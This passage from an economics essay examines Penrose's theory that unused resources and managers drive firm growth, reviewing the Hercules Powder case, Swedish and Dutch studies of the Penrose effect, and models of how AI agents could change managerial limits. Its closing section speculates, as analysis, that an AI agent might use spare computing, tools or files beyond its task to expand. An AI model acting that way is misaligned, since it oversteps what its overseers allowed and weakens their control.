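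Lockett and Thompson (2004), in *Edith Penrose's Contributions to the Resource-based View*, accept that Penrose mainly aimed to explain growth. But they reject Rugman and Verbeke's arguments because her account of how a firm's past shapes what it can do next anticipated many of the resource-based view's main ideas. Lockett (2005), in *Edith Penrose's legacy to the resource-based view*, similarly argues that firms differ because their histories differ.

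Lockett and Thompson seem to have the stronger argument. Barney needed to assume that firms differ and continue to differ, and Penrose had explained why they would. But she had not asked his question, and his answer explains little about why a firm expands.

Barney's work is also only one part of the resource-based view. In a comment on Klein's (2007) blog post *Empirical Research in the RBV*, Mahoney complained that a critic had defined the view too narrowly. He pointed to a Penrosean branch, which studies how fast firms grow and what they diversify into, and to a branch that studies firms' capabilities.

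### Chandler and the large corporation

Alfred Chandler developed an account of growth much like Penrose's by studying the history of large American companies. In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), he described how companies such as General Motors and DuPont reorganised into divisions. The managers of each division ran one line of business, while executives at head office planned for the whole company. He learned of Penrose's book only when his own was nearly finished, and wrote that her findings "have many similarities with mine".

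Lazonick dates Chandler's first mention of Penrose to 1968, but Langlois quotes this remark from *Strategy and Structure*, published in 1962. They agree that her theory came too late to guide Chandler's research for that book, which makes the book better evidence for her theory than his later work. Chandler's and Penrose's studies still overlap, because Hercules, which Penrose studied, had once been part of DuPont, one of Chandler's main cases.

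Splitting a company into divisions eases the managerial limit on growth. If one manager runs the bread business and another runs the biscuit business, the owner no longer has to settle delivery times for both and can think about what to do next. Lazonick argues that this worked only when a company's businesses shared technology or markets, because the executives had to understand them. In the 1960s, many American conglomerates bought unrelated businesses, believing that a good manager could manage anything. These conglomerates became unmanageable and collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. Penrose's theory gives a reason to expect such failures, since much of what a manager knows is about a particular business.

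In *The Visible Hand*, Chandler described the "constant pressure" of underused units and, as Langlois notes, also saw companies take on new activities for defensive reasons. Defensive expansion is closer to what Barney's branch would expect, but Chandler was mainly interested in companies that expanded to use what they had.

In Chandler's account, the pressure to grow comes from costs that stay the same however much a company sells. If a bread factory and its delivery network cost $1 million a year, that comes to $1 a loaf at a million loaves and 25 cents at four million. Chandler called the savings from pushing more goods through the same system "economies of speed". He was writing here about factories and distribution, so his account of growth depends less than Penrose's on what managers have learned.

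### Dynamic capabilities

Teece and his colleagues developed the third branch in the 1990s. They defined dynamic capabilities as a firm's ability to "integrate, build, and reconfigure" its competences in a rapidly changing environment. A bakery that makes good bread has an ordinary capability. It also has a dynamic one if it can notice when customers stop eating bread, learn to make something else and reorganise its staff around the new product.

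Augier and Teece keep Penrose's growth mechanism, which they call a "weak form" of the dynamic capabilities approach. But they doubt that underused managers are the main reason firms grow. The other causes they cite are changes in markets and technology, investment in research, and the large gains that growth can bring to both managers and shareholders. They also complain that "the whole inimitability story is missing" from her theory.

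Their criticism that Penrose saw learning as an opportunity and not a necessity seems unfair. In a passage that Kor and Mahoney quote, she warned that even a firm with a revolutionary innovation and a patent must expect that "in time it will be overtaken" unless it keeps developing its advantage. Still, the dynamic capabilities approach gives this threat much more weight. A bakery whose ovens and staff are fully occupied would have few unused services to prompt a change, but it might still have to change because a competitor had found a better way to bake.

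Augier and Teece think that explaining long-run profitability also explains much of a firm's growth. That is true if managers reinvest profits, as Penrose assumed they would. But a bakery whose owner withdraws the profits can be very profitable and adapt quickly without ever opening a second shop.

### A theory of learning

Lazonick reads Penrose's book as a theory of how organisations learn. This learning is collective, because people learn to do things together that none of them could do alone, and cumulative, because each step builds on earlier ones. He argues that Chandler explained in *The Visible Hand* how companies use their abilities but largely ignored how they develop them, which was Penrose's main concern. Chandler turned to learning in *Scale and Scope* (1990) and his later books.

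The 1995 foreword quoted in *Knowledge Creation in the Learning Firm* supports this reading. In it, Penrose based growth on "the cumulative growth of collective knowledge".

In Lazonick's theory, which builds on the work of Penrose and Chandler, a company pays for its employees to learn together so that they can develop a better product. This is expensive, but the cost per unit becomes low if the product sells widely. Eventually the product matures and no longer requires all of the employees' skills. The company then has a reason to use some of the profits from that business to move the employees into a related one.

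Unused abilities come late in this sequence. They help explain what the company does after its first product matures, but not why it first paid for the learning, when it had nothing idle to use. This is less of a problem for Penrose's theory, because much of the learning in it happens during ordinary work, like the bakery driver's discovery about the cafés.

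## Do unused resources in fact lead firms to expand?

There is fairly good evidence that firms expand in directions that suit their existing resources, but much less that those resources were idle beforehand or that their idleness caused the expansion. Penrose's own case study, of the Hercules Powder Company, comes closest to showing the whole process, because she could ask the managers why they had acted as they did.

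### How an explosives maker moved into chemicals

When demand for explosives fell sharply after the First World War, treated cotton was the obvious product for Hercules to sell in other markets. According to Penrose, the company increased its annual output for lacquers and similar uses from 100,000 pounds in 1918 to 28 million pounds in 1944, and cut the price from 75 to 33 cents a pound. Some customers who had been making their own stopped and bought from Hercules instead.

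But Hercules's managers didn't expect cotton to keep all their people busy. In 1919 they set up a research department to look for other products, and it settled on pine stumps, which contain rosin, turpentine and pine oil (called "naval stores" in the trade). Loggers had left millions of these stumps in the American South. Hercules had chemists who could purify the rosin, and it could use its own dynamite to blast the stumps out of the ground.

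The managers were also sure that rosin tapped from living trees would stay expensive for years, because loggers had felled so many pines during the war. Hercules built a plant in Mississippi in 1920, but the young trees grew, the price of tapped rosin collapsed, and the new business lost money for many years. In 1935 naval stores were the company's second-largest investment but brought in the smallest share of its sales. Hercules nearly gave up before its chemists learned to turn rosin into ingredients for paint, varnish and eventually synthetic rubber. Idle chemists gave the managers a reason to look for a new business but didn't help them forecast the price of rosin.

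The wartime cellulose gum was more successful. Hercules advertised the gum, abbreviated CMC, in the trade papers with the question "What do you see in CMC?" Makers of ice cream, lotions and cosmetics found it useful as a stabiliser. Oil companies put it in drilling mud, a use nobody at Hercules had anticipated. Penrose called this "an almost perfect example" of a firm creating demand because it wanted to use resources it already had.

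A purchase in 1956 fits her theory even more closely. Hercules made its purified cotton from linters, the short fuzz left on cotton seeds. Poor supplies of linters had left the staff of its Virginia cellulose plant with too little to do, so the company looked for something to occupy them. It found the Huron Milling Company, a small family firm that made food flavourings from wheat flour, bought it and put it under the cellulose department. The managers knew about the idle staff before they chose the new activity, and they had to acquire a whole company to use those staff. The timing also depended on Huron's owners, who wanted to retire.

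A firm can also stay in a bad business because it wants to keep its people busy. In 1931 Hercules bought a maker of papermaking chemicals that also sold casein, a milk product used in paper. Imported casein later became much cheaper. Hercules wanted to use the organisation and sales staff it had, so it tried to develop a chemical substitute for them to sell. It dropped casein in 1953, after what Penrose called "many years of unsatisfactory performance".

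### What one successful firm can show

The Hercules case shows that managers sometimes reason as Penrose said they do. Hercules regularly reviewed its resources and asked "What have we got to offer?", and by 1952 products from research done after 1930 made up 40 per cent of its sales. A researcher with only the company's accounts would have seen that it bought a flour mill and might have attributed the purchase to a fashion for diversification.

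The Hercules case can't show how common such reasoning is. Penrose designed it to illustrate her theory, and she expected to find the same pattern in other "long-established successful firms". That group excludes companies that had idle plants in 1919 and closed in 1921. Langlois thinks her understanding of growth came from what she saw at Hercules, although her book never mentions the company. If so, Hercules can't be an independent test of the theory. Before publishing the article, Penrose asked the company what had happened since she finished it in 1956, and the company told her it had mostly been more of the same. That is reassuring about her accuracy, but it isn't evidence about other firms.

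The magazine Distillations explains the move into chemicals differently, as a matter of survival, since Hercules realised that it couldn't depend on wartime contracts. Cyert and March would have expected a company whose profits were in danger to search for new products, whether or not it had spare chemists. The end of the war reduced demand and idled the plant at the same time, so we can't separate the two causes using this case alone. A comparison with Atlas Powder, the other company created when the courts broke up DuPont, might help. If the two companies had different idle resources in 1918, Penrose's theory predicts that they would have moved into different products.

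Penrose concluded that Hercules's managerial and technical staff had also probably rarely been fully occupied, yet the company grew only moderately fast. She attributed this to its caution about unfamiliar technology. It stayed out of polystyrene, a cheap new plastic made from petrochemicals, because its chemists had little experience with them. It also wouldn't make finished lacquers, because its customers would then have stopped showing its salesmen around their factories. These reasons were plausible, but they mean that an outsider could not have predicted how much Hercules would expand from how much of its capacity was idle.

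*How Financialization Destroyed Hercules Powder Co*, a paper for the Business History Conference, describes how the company turned from innovation to massive buybacks of its own shares from the late 1980s. It had far fewer employees by 2008, when the chemical company Ashland bought it. The paper blames the belief that companies should be run for their shareholders. How much harm the buybacks did is open to dispute, but they show that a firm with decades of accumulated knowledge may still prefer to give its cash to shareholders.

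### What larger samples show about direction

If firms expand to use spare resources, the kind of resource should influence which businesses they enter. Chatterjee and Wernerfelt (1991) developed this idea and examined it empirically in *The link between resources and type of diversification*. They associated diversification into related businesses with spare physical resources, most kinds of spare knowledge, and money from outside the firm, and diversification into unrelated businesses with money from inside the firm.

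The difference between borrowed money and a firm's own cash makes sense. A bakery that asks a bank for a loan to buy a car wash has to explain its plan, and the bank may doubt that bakers can run one. If the bakery has the same sum in its own account, it needs no outside approval. The oil companies Jensen described, which bought retailers and mines, had plenty of their own cash. Because a firm can spend such cash in any industry, Penrose's claim that unused resources shape the direction of a firm's growth applies mainly to specialised resources.

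To test that claim, a researcher needs to measure how closely two industries are related without looking at which firms entered both. Neffke and Henning (2013), in *Skill relatedness and firm diversification*, measured relatedness using workers' job changes. Workers tend to move to industries that value the skills they already have, so large flows of workers between two industries suggest that the two need similar skills.

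As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people leave bakeries in a year, and cafés do 2 per cent of all hiring. If skills made no difference, about 20 of the 1,000 would go to cafés. If 200 do, that is ten times the expected number, and the two industries probably have skills in common. Bakers may also move to hotels in large numbers, although official classifications put hotels and bakeries far apart.

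Neffke and Henning found that firms were far more likely to enter industries that used similar skills to their main business than industries that did not. In an earlier working paper, *Skill-relatedness and firm diversification* (2009), they estimated that entry was more than 100 times as likely. Similarity in skills also predicted entry better than official industry classifications or supply links between industries. Companies also more often acquire firms in industries to which their workers could easily transfer, and are less likely to sell those firms later.

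The ratio of 100 is large, but both events it compares are rare. If one bakery in 100,000 enters a particular unrelated industry in a year and one in 1,000 enters a related one, the ratio is 100, yet 999 of every 1,000 bakeries have stayed out of the related industry. Skills could therefore be a very good predictor of which industry a firm enters but a very poor predictor of whether it enters a new industry at all. The comparison also doesn't show that firms had idle staff. A bakery whose staff were all busy would also find a café easier to run than a car wash, and might hire new people to run it.

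Resources other than skills may matter more to a firm's growth. In *Bottleneck resources, market relatedness, and the dynamics of organizational growth*, Chang, Eggers and Keum (2022) point out that a firm needs several resources to enter a market and can fail for lack of one. They argue that the resources that are hardest to buy or sell therefore shape the direction in which a firm grows. They think these are more often market resources, such as relationships with customers, than technology.

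Hercules did something similar when it began making Parlon, a chlorinated rubber for paints. Neither Parlon's raw materials nor its production involved cellulose, but Hercules already knew the paint makers. Penrose allowed for this by describing firms as having a market base as well as a technological one. That makes her theory more realistic but also easier to fit to any move a firm makes, since a new product often shares either chemistry or customers with an old one.

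### Do firms with more to spare grow faster?

Penrose thought a resource helps a firm grow if people can find further uses for it, while Barney focused on resources that competitors can't copy or replace. In *An Assessment of Resource-Based Theorizing on Firm Growth and Suggestions for the Future*, Nason and Wiklund (2018) compared the two ideas in a meta-analysis of earlier studies. They found that versatile resources were associated with higher growth, but resources that met Barney's criteria were not.

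This is good evidence that Penrose's theory is a better guide to growth than Barney's, which is unsurprising, since Barney's was about profit. But the result fits a theory of flexible resources as well as a theory of idle ones, because a versatile resource can be fully occupied. A baker who can also keep accounts and drive the van is useful to a growing bakery even if she never has a free hour.

Mishina, Pollock and Porac (2004), in *Are more resources always better for growth?*, studied how slack, or unused resources, related to short-term revenue growth in 112 manufacturing firms. They distinguished spare money from spare staff, and firms adding products from firms expanding their markets. Firms adding products generally grew more slowly, though less so if they had spare money. Spare staff helped firms expand their markets but slowed the growth of those adding products.

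A bakery shows why this might happen. If two of its bakers have spare time, they can start making bread for the next town right away. If the bakery starts making jam, they will first have to learn how, and the manager may be tempted to give them the work because they are free, even though they aren't very good at it. With spare cash, she could hire someone who already knows how to make jam.

The result fits poorly with a simple version of Penrose's theory, in which spare people of any kind push a firm into new activities. It fits better with her actual theory, since she thought that people's abilities came from the particular work they had done. Short-term revenue is also a harsh test for a new product. By that measure, Hercules's pine-stump business would have looked like a mistake for most of the 1920s. Still, Mishina and colleagues' findings suggest that idle staff most readily lead a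 firm to expand what it already does.

### Why idle capacity is hard to measure

*Penrose's "unused services"* noted in 2012 that researchers had not examined the idea enough, even though it is central to her theory. One reason is that company accounts show how many people a firm employs and what it pays them, but not how much spare time they have or what they could do with it.

Researchers therefore usually infer slack from ratios. Some divide a company's selling and administrative expenses by its sales and treat a high figure as a sign of spare capacity, but it could just as easily reflect high salaries or an expensive advertising campaign. This ratio also combines people and equipment, which have different roles in Penrose's theory. Others compare a firm's employees per dollar of sales with the figure for similar firms, which at least measures people separately. Neither method would detect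 the unused skill of the cake decorator who spends three days a week behind the counter, because she is busy serving customers.

Even a researcher who counted spare staff accurately wouldn't know why they were there. Suppose three bakeries each have sales of $800,000 and ten employees, while similar bakeries manage with eight. The researcher would record two spare employees at each. The next year, sales at all three rise to $1 million.

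| Why the bakery had two extra people | Why its sales rose by 25% |
|---|---|
| The bakers had found a faster way to work | The manager looked for something for them to do and began supplying hotels |
| The owner had hired them early for a shop she was about to open | The shop opened |
| Roadworks had kept customers away | The roadworks ended |

Only the first bakery grew for Penrose's reason. At the second, the plan to grow caused the slack, rather than the reverse. The third never expanded. Its sales were temporarily low, which made it look overstaffed, and the recovery then looked like growth. A study of thousands of such bakeries would find a strong link between slack and later growth, but a larger sample wouldn't help distinguish these three cases.

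The second case is probably common. Penrose thought that new managers needed time to learn a firm's business, so a sensible company that plans to expand will hire some of them beforehand. The better its managers understand this limit on growth, the more misleading its accounts will be as evidence that unused managerial resources drive growth, because the company planned to expand before it hired the extra managers.

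A researcher can avoid this problem by finding firms that acquired spare capacity for reasons unrelated to their plans or their customers. Hercules had unplanned spare capacity after the armistice of 1918, but it also lost its customers. A tool that suddenly lets employees work faster is a more promising case, because the employer already pays for the freed hours and customers still want the same things.

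### What happens to hours freed by AI tools?

AI chatbots have provided something close to this test. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average.

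More than 80 per cent of them said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure. Official records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the eleven occupations. Chatbots did create new tasks for about 8 per cent of workers, but some of these wouldn't count as growth, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

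This fits Penrose's theory only loosely. People used their spare time, as she would have expected, but there is little sign that it led their employers into new activities. The size of the saving may explain why. In an office of 33 people, 3 per cent adds up to one full-time job, but it comes as about an hour a week for each person. A manager can ask someone with a free week to investigate a new market, but she can't do much with 33 separate hours. She may not even know about them, since the people who saved them can easily find something else to do.

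The Danish workers chose how much to use chatbots, so those who used them most may have differed from the others in other ways. Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton (2025) avoided this problem in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* by choosing at random which of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies would get an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did.

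Workers therefore seem to have kept some of the saved time for themselves by working less in the evenings, as one would expect if nobody asked them to do more. Pitelis's objection that managers may value their spare time also applies to their staff.

Both studies are weak tests of whether idle capacity makes a firm expand. The tools were much less capable than today's, and six months or even two years is a short time for a company to develop a new line of business. In the experiment, people with the assistant worked alongside colleagues without it, so a manager would have found it hard to reorganise a department around the time saved. The Danish survey didn't cover general managers, whose free hours matter most in Penrose's theory.

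## Do managers in fact limit the rate of growth, and could AI lift the limit?

Firms that grow unusually fast in one period tend to grow more slowly in the next, as Penrose's theory of the managerial limit predicts. Whether a shortage of managers causes the slowdown is much less certain, because few studies have measured managers. AI that does managerial work will speed up a firm's growth only if a shortage of managers was holding it back.

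Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, expect firms with foresight to slow their growth voluntarily, because their existing operations would otherwise suffer. A firm without foresight might keep growing at the same rate and become badly run. Its growth figures would show no slowdown, even though it had reached the same limit.

### Japanese multinationals and German boards

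Tan and Mahoney studied Japanese multinationals that had entered American industries. They found that rapid expansion in one period reduced growth in the next in industries with high levels of tacit knowledge (knowledge that is hard to put into words), globalisation and unionisation. Penrose would have expected the result for tacit knowledge, because new managers take longer to become useful when what they need to know is hard to write down. We wouldn't expect a slowdown due purely to chance to depend on the kind of industry. The result for unions is harder to interpret, since a union might slow hiring however much time the managers had.

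Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte (2012), in *Managerial services and complexity in a firm's expansion process*, came closer to observing the limit itself. They followed 91 large German companies between 1985 and 2007 and recorded 5,848 cases in which one founded or took control of a subsidiary. They also recorded who sat on each company's management board, which legally runs a German company, and how long each pair of members had served together. If two members have served for five years and a third for two, the three pairs have shared five, two and two years, an average of three.

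They then compared the board in one three-year period with the company's growth in the next. They measured growth as the number of new subsidiaries relative to existing ones, and a typical company added about 17 for every 100 it already had. Each extra year of shared service on the board was associated with about 9 per cent higher growth, which would raise 17 to about 19. Companies whose boards grew by a third had about 6 per cent higher growth. Companies that entered one industry unrelated to their existing businesses had about 7 per cent lower growth in the next period.

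Companies that added many subsidiaries in the first period also seemed to grow more slowly in the second. But once Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte accounted for how unfamiliar the new industries and countries were, the number of new subsidiaries no longer had a statistically significant effect. Penrose expected some kinds of expansion to need much more managerial work than others, so this fits her theory better than a rule that any fast growth must slow later growth.

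The German study is the best evidence here that managers affect growth, because it measures them directly. But the plan to grow may have come before the change to the board. For example, a company might appoint a board member for Asia because it already plans to buy businesses there. Boards that are doing well may also stay together longer. Adding the two board measures to the analysis raised the share of variation in growth that it could explain only from 21.6 to 23.4 per cent.

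### Growth after growth in Sweden and the Netherlands

*Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It repeats, with Dutch data, a 2011 study by Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and Girma of 11,525 Swedish firms. Both studies measure growth by number of employees and separate internal growth, in which a firm hires people itself, from growth by acquisition.

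In Sweden between 1987 and 1996, a firm whose internal growth was 10 percentage points higher in one year had internal growth about 1 point lower in the next. Acquisitions, however, raised later internal growth. The 2011 article concluded that a firm could escape the managerial limit by buying other firms, because acquisitions bring resources and knowledge it couldn't have developed from what it already had.

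The Dutch study's main analysis covers 144,705 firms and 613,336 yearly observations from 2011 to 2019. The abstract gives 128,368 firms and the years 2011 to 2016, figures that match none of the analyses in the text. They may be left over from an earlier version, since the employment records come from one database up to 2016 and another after that.

Lucini-Paioni and colleagues confirmed the slowdown in Dutch firms and found it much stronger than in Sweden. A firm whose internal growth was 10 points higher in one year grew by about 4.4 points less in the next. Suppose a chain of bakeries usually adds 5 per cent to its staff each year but adds 15 per cent this year. Next year it would add about 4 per cent on the Swedish estimate, but less than 1 per cent on the Dutch one. The slowdown appeared in small and large firms and in young and old ones. Firms that had grown by at least 20 per cent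 a year for three years slowed down about as much after a year of faster growth as other firms.

The Dutch and Swedish results on acquisitions contradict each other. By the article's calculation, 10 points more growth by acquisition reduced later internal growth by 0.09 points in the Netherlands but raised it by 0.84 points in Sweden. The Dutch effect looks tiny partly because the study measures acquisitions by the logarithm of the number of people acquired, so 10 points means acquiring about 10 per cent more people, such as 22 instead of 20. By the same calculation, acquiring twice as many people would reduce internal growth by about 0.6 points.

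The results changed when Lucini-Paioni and colleagues looked back over four years instead of one. Only 71,387 firms had long enough records for this analysis.

| When the earlier growth took place | Effect of 10 points more internal growth | Effect of 10 points more growth by acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year before | −4.7 points | −0.03 points (not statistically significant) |
| 2 years before | −1.3 points | +0.18 points |
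| 3 years before | −0.9 points | +0.11 points |
| 4 years before | −0.5 points | +0.08 points |

The initial harm from acquisitions is clear when the analysis covers the previous one, two or three years, but it is too small to distinguish from zero when the analysis covers four. The later benefit is clear in every version that covers enough years to include it. Over all four years, 10 points more growth by acquisition raised internal growth by 0.21 points, about a quarter of the Swedish figure.

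Penrose's theory offers an explanation for the delay. In the year after a bakery buys a competitor, its managers have to combine two payrolls and two sets of suppliers. Afterwards, they have time to spare, and the competitor's staff and customers to build on. The theory may also explain why Sweden looked different. The Dutch firms were smaller, with about 13 employees on average compared with 42 in Sweden, and they grew internally in 89 per cent of the years in which they made an acquisition, compared with 42 per cent in Sweden. The initial harm was more than ten times as large in firms with fewer than about 11 employees as in larger ones, and such small firms would have few managers to spare.

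But the early fall could simply come from cutting duplicate jobs. A bakery that buys another doesn't need two bookkeepers, and if it lets one go, the records show negative internal growth even if its managers have plenty of time. The study has no measure of managers that could separate the two explanations.

Lucini-Paioni and colleagues also concluded that acquisitions in moderately related industries helped most, counting two industries as related if they traded heavily with each other. The estimates support this only weakly, because the differences between related and unrelated acquisitions are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

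### Would growth slow down anyway?

A firm's growth can fall after a fast year even if it has more managers than it needs. Suppose a bakery needs ten people. One December, two new bakers overlap with the two they are replacing, so the payroll lists twelve people, and by the next December it lists ten again. This is recorded as growth of 20 per cent followed by a fall of 17 per cent, although the bakery never expanded. One or two people can make this much difference in a small firm, and nearly half of the Dutch observations come from firms with fewer than about 11 employees.

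The way researchers analyse the data can add to the problem. The Dutch study compares each firm with its own average to set aside lasting differences between firms. With only a few years of data, one very good year raises that average and makes the other years look worse by comparison. Suppose growth were pure chance and a researcher had four pairs of consecutive years for each firm. On average, this method would show a firm growing 2.5 points less after a year in which it had grown 10 points more. With nine pairs, it would show 1.1 points less.

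The Dutch firms have about four observations each and the Swedish firms about nine. The studies also adjust for firm size, age and other factors, so these figures don't apply exactly. If the Swedish study made the same kind of comparison, its slowdown of 1 point is no larger than chance could produce. The Dutch slowdown of 4.4 points is larger, but part of it may not be real, and part of the difference between the two countries may not be either.

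In an earlier conference paper on the Swedish data, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007) used a method meant to avoid this distortion. They studied 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade and found a statistically significant slowdown only when they restricted the analysis to years in which a firm was growing. They argued that these were the right years to study because Penrose's theory was about growing firms. But this selects years by the outcome the study is trying to explain, so the result is fairly weak support for her prediction.

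Firms may also run out of easy opportunities. A bakery that signed up every hotel in town last year can't do so again this year, however many managers it has. People look for new business close to what they already do, so a growing firm uses up its nearest opportunities first and then has to search further away. Lockett and colleagues thought this was probably more important than the strain on managers. They cited the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that the cost of absorbing new people was very high, because it seemed to have little visible effect on firms' growth rates. Lockett and colleagues concluded that the slowdown was real but that Penrose had been too optimistic about how easily managers could keep finding new uses for their resources.

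Lucini-Paioni and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. The slowdown stayed the same when they accounted for how many firms were opening, closing and launching new products in each industry and region. It also remained when they measured growth over periods of up to four years, which should smooth out temporary changes in the payroll. A regional slump or a badly timed headcount is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But these checks can't show whether a particular bakery has run out of hotels to sell to.

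A better test would use firms that lost an experienced manager unexpectedly, for example through a sudden death. If managers limit growth, those firms should expand more slowly than similar firms that lost nobody, and the difference should be largest among firms that were already expanding. Neither customer demand nor chance would explain that pattern.

### When a firm can copy its managers

Lucini-Paioni and colleagues expect AI to change the managerial bottleneck, but their data end in 2019, before any firm could buy much managerial work as software. Penrose thought the bottleneck existed because new managers need time to learn how a particular firm works. An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a search engine or a file system. Agents could shorten the learning time because a firm can copy them. Once one agent has the records and instructions it needs to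 plan a new bakery, a second copy can start with all of them, so the chain doesn't have to wait a year for a newcomer to learn the business.

However, a copy has only the information that somebody has given the original. If nobody has recorded that the head baker means an hour when he says the rolls will be "a bit late", all ten copies of the agent will send the van at the wrong time. Copying removes the delay in passing on knowledge, but the firm still has to record that knowledge first.

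Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest copying could lead to larger firms. A firm can use the data its agents produce as they work to improve them, and then give every copy the improvement. If an agent at one branch finds a better way to schedule flour deliveries, every other branch can use it straight away. Hadfield and Koh also think AI could make it cheaper for one firm to maintain many different capabilities, and so enter more industries. Their chapter surveys possibilities for economists to study and doesn't test them.

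More capable agents may not be enough. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model that separates competence, or how well people and AI agents do their tasks, from coordination, or how well they work together. In their numerical example, the best number of workers in a firm is

*m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1*

where *c* measures coordination. If *c* is 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. It rises to about 16 at 0.9 and 57 at 0.97. As *c* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and beyond that point a larger firm always produces more per worker, so a single firm could supply a very large market.

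The formula doesn't include competence. If every worker became twice as good at every task, the firm would produce twice as much, but its best size would still be 6. A chain of bakeries that bought very capable AI planners would therefore have no reason to grow, unless the planners were also better at working together.

Imas and colleagues describe their model's results as scenarios, not forecasts. They cite evidence that today's agents still coordinate poorly. In a September 2026 interview, for instance, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs by leading AI systems to agents working together. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, used simulations and records of real agents at work and found that groups of agents organised like human teams often did worse than other arrangements. Agents lost information when they handed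 work over, and checking one another's work added to the burden. Groups did better when every agent could inspect a shared, lasting record of the work. A firm might therefore gain little by putting agents into its existing management structure.

The effect of AI on growth may also depend on what a firm does. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI could support larger firms by helping managers supervise more people and by reducing the information lost between layers of management, provided the firm's knowledge stays useful. If this argument, which is again theoretical, is right, AI would be more likely to enlarge a brickworks than a company whose methods go out of date every year.

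Most of this work is about how large firms will be, whereas Penrose's limit is on how fast they grow. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a giant firm becomes the best arrangement once coordination is good enough, but the model doesn't cover how long a real company would take to grow that large. The company would still have to find sites, sign contracts and win customers, and somebody would have to approve its plans.

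### Decisions and checks that still need a person

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models how many people one manager can supervise when AI takes over only part of the work. If each employee takes up 10 per cent of a manager's time, she can supervise ten. Suppose software eventually does all the routine coordination, but decisions that are hard to reverse still take up 2 per cent of her time per employee. She can then supervise at most fifty. There would be no maximum if those decisions took none of her time.

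Farach assumes that some decisions will always need a person and doesn't measure how many. The model also keeps the number of managers fixed. A firm whose managers each already supervised fifty employees could still grow by adding managers, but the new managers would have to learn the business, so Penrose's limit would apply again.

There is some evidence that AI is already changing management. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 American public companies, which had fewer layers of management after they adopted AI. This suggests that they could run their existing business with a simpler hierarchy, but not that they grew faster. If a company dismisses the managers whose time AI has freed, it has chosen to save money rather than use those managers to expand.

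In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the main limit to be people's capacity to check what AI has done. In their model, the cost of getting AI to do a task keeps falling, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because people have limited time. An agent might draw up plans for a hundred new bakeries overnight, but someone who knows the business could take weeks to find the three that would lose money. They doubt that a second AI system would solve the problem, because it might miss the same mistakes as the first.

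They also worry about who will check the work in future. People usually learn to judge work by first doing simpler versions of it, and AI may take over those junior jobs. A chain that gave all its shop managers' work to software could expand quickly for a few years, then have nobody left who could tell a good plan from a bad one.

This is also a model, but of the whole economy rather than one firm. In it, firms can skip the checks, which can be profitable if somebody else bears the losses from their mistakes. Such a firm would exceed the managerial limit and become less efficient, much like one that hires too many managers at once, but it might take longer to notice the damage.

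The earlier model of a chain of bakeries shows how fast a firm could grow if some work still needs people. With 100 shops and 100 days of managers' time a week, the chain could grow by 10 per cent a year. Suppose software does everything except the decisions and checks that need a person, so that managers spend 0.2 days a week on each existing shop instead of 0.8, and 1 day on each new one instead of 2. That leaves 80 days, enough to open 80 shops and grow by 80 per cent, although the chain might well run out of customers or good sites first.

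If it opened all 80, running 180 shops would take 36 days a week in the second year. With the same managers, it could then open only 64 more, and growth would fall to 36 per cent. The limit would be much higher than before, but the Penrose effect would remain, and growth would slow by far more percentage points.

Software could also weaken the incentive to grow that idle managers create. When a salaried manager finishes opening a shop, a chain has a reason to find her another project, but it can stop renting an AI planner. A chain that uses AI planners can expand faster when it wants to, but it has less idle managerial time giving it a reason to expand. The people who make the remaining decisions could still have idle hours, though probably fewer.

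Researchers could test whether AI has lifted the limit by comparing firms that adopt such software early with similar firms that adopt it later. If managers were holding growth back, the early adopters should keep growing quickly for longer. If they grow no faster and slow down just as much after a good year, people may still have to check the software's work, or managers may never have been the main limit. To tell which, the researchers would have to record how managers spend their time, which neither the Swedish nor the Dutch study did.

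## Why might idle capability push an AI system to expand, and why might it not?

A firm can use AI to do managerial work, but we can also treat the AI system itself as the firm and ask whether its idle capacity would lead it to do more. Apparently nobody has published an analogy like this that starts from Penrose. Her theory is about people who run companies, so it can suggest what to look for in an AI system but can't show that it is there.

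AI systems usually have unused services. A company that wants software to sort invoices can't buy only the part of an AI model that reads invoices. It gets a model that can also draft contracts and translate Portuguese, much as the bakery had to buy a whole van. An AI agent may also have computing time left in its budget, and access to tools and files that its task doesn't require.

An AI system with idle capability might expand even if growth is not its goal, because more resources would help it achieve the goal it does have, or because training has left it with a habit of using whatever is available. The people who run it might also keep finding it new work.

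### Does an AI system meet the conditions?

Idle capacity leads a firm to expand only if someone has an aim it could serve, sees a use for it, gives up little by pursuing that use, and has the authority to act. An AI agent has an aim at least in the thin sense that its instructions and training make some results count as better than others. Some of these aims can be completed, such as sorting this month's invoices, while others are open-ended, such as keeping the company's costs as low as possible.

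A language model may be better than a manager at thinking of uses for a spare hour, because it has learned from text about almost every kind of work. But somebody has to start it. Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks today's systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". This is a fair description of a chatbot between questions, but it is less true of an agent that somebody has set to work for several days or scheduled to start every morning.

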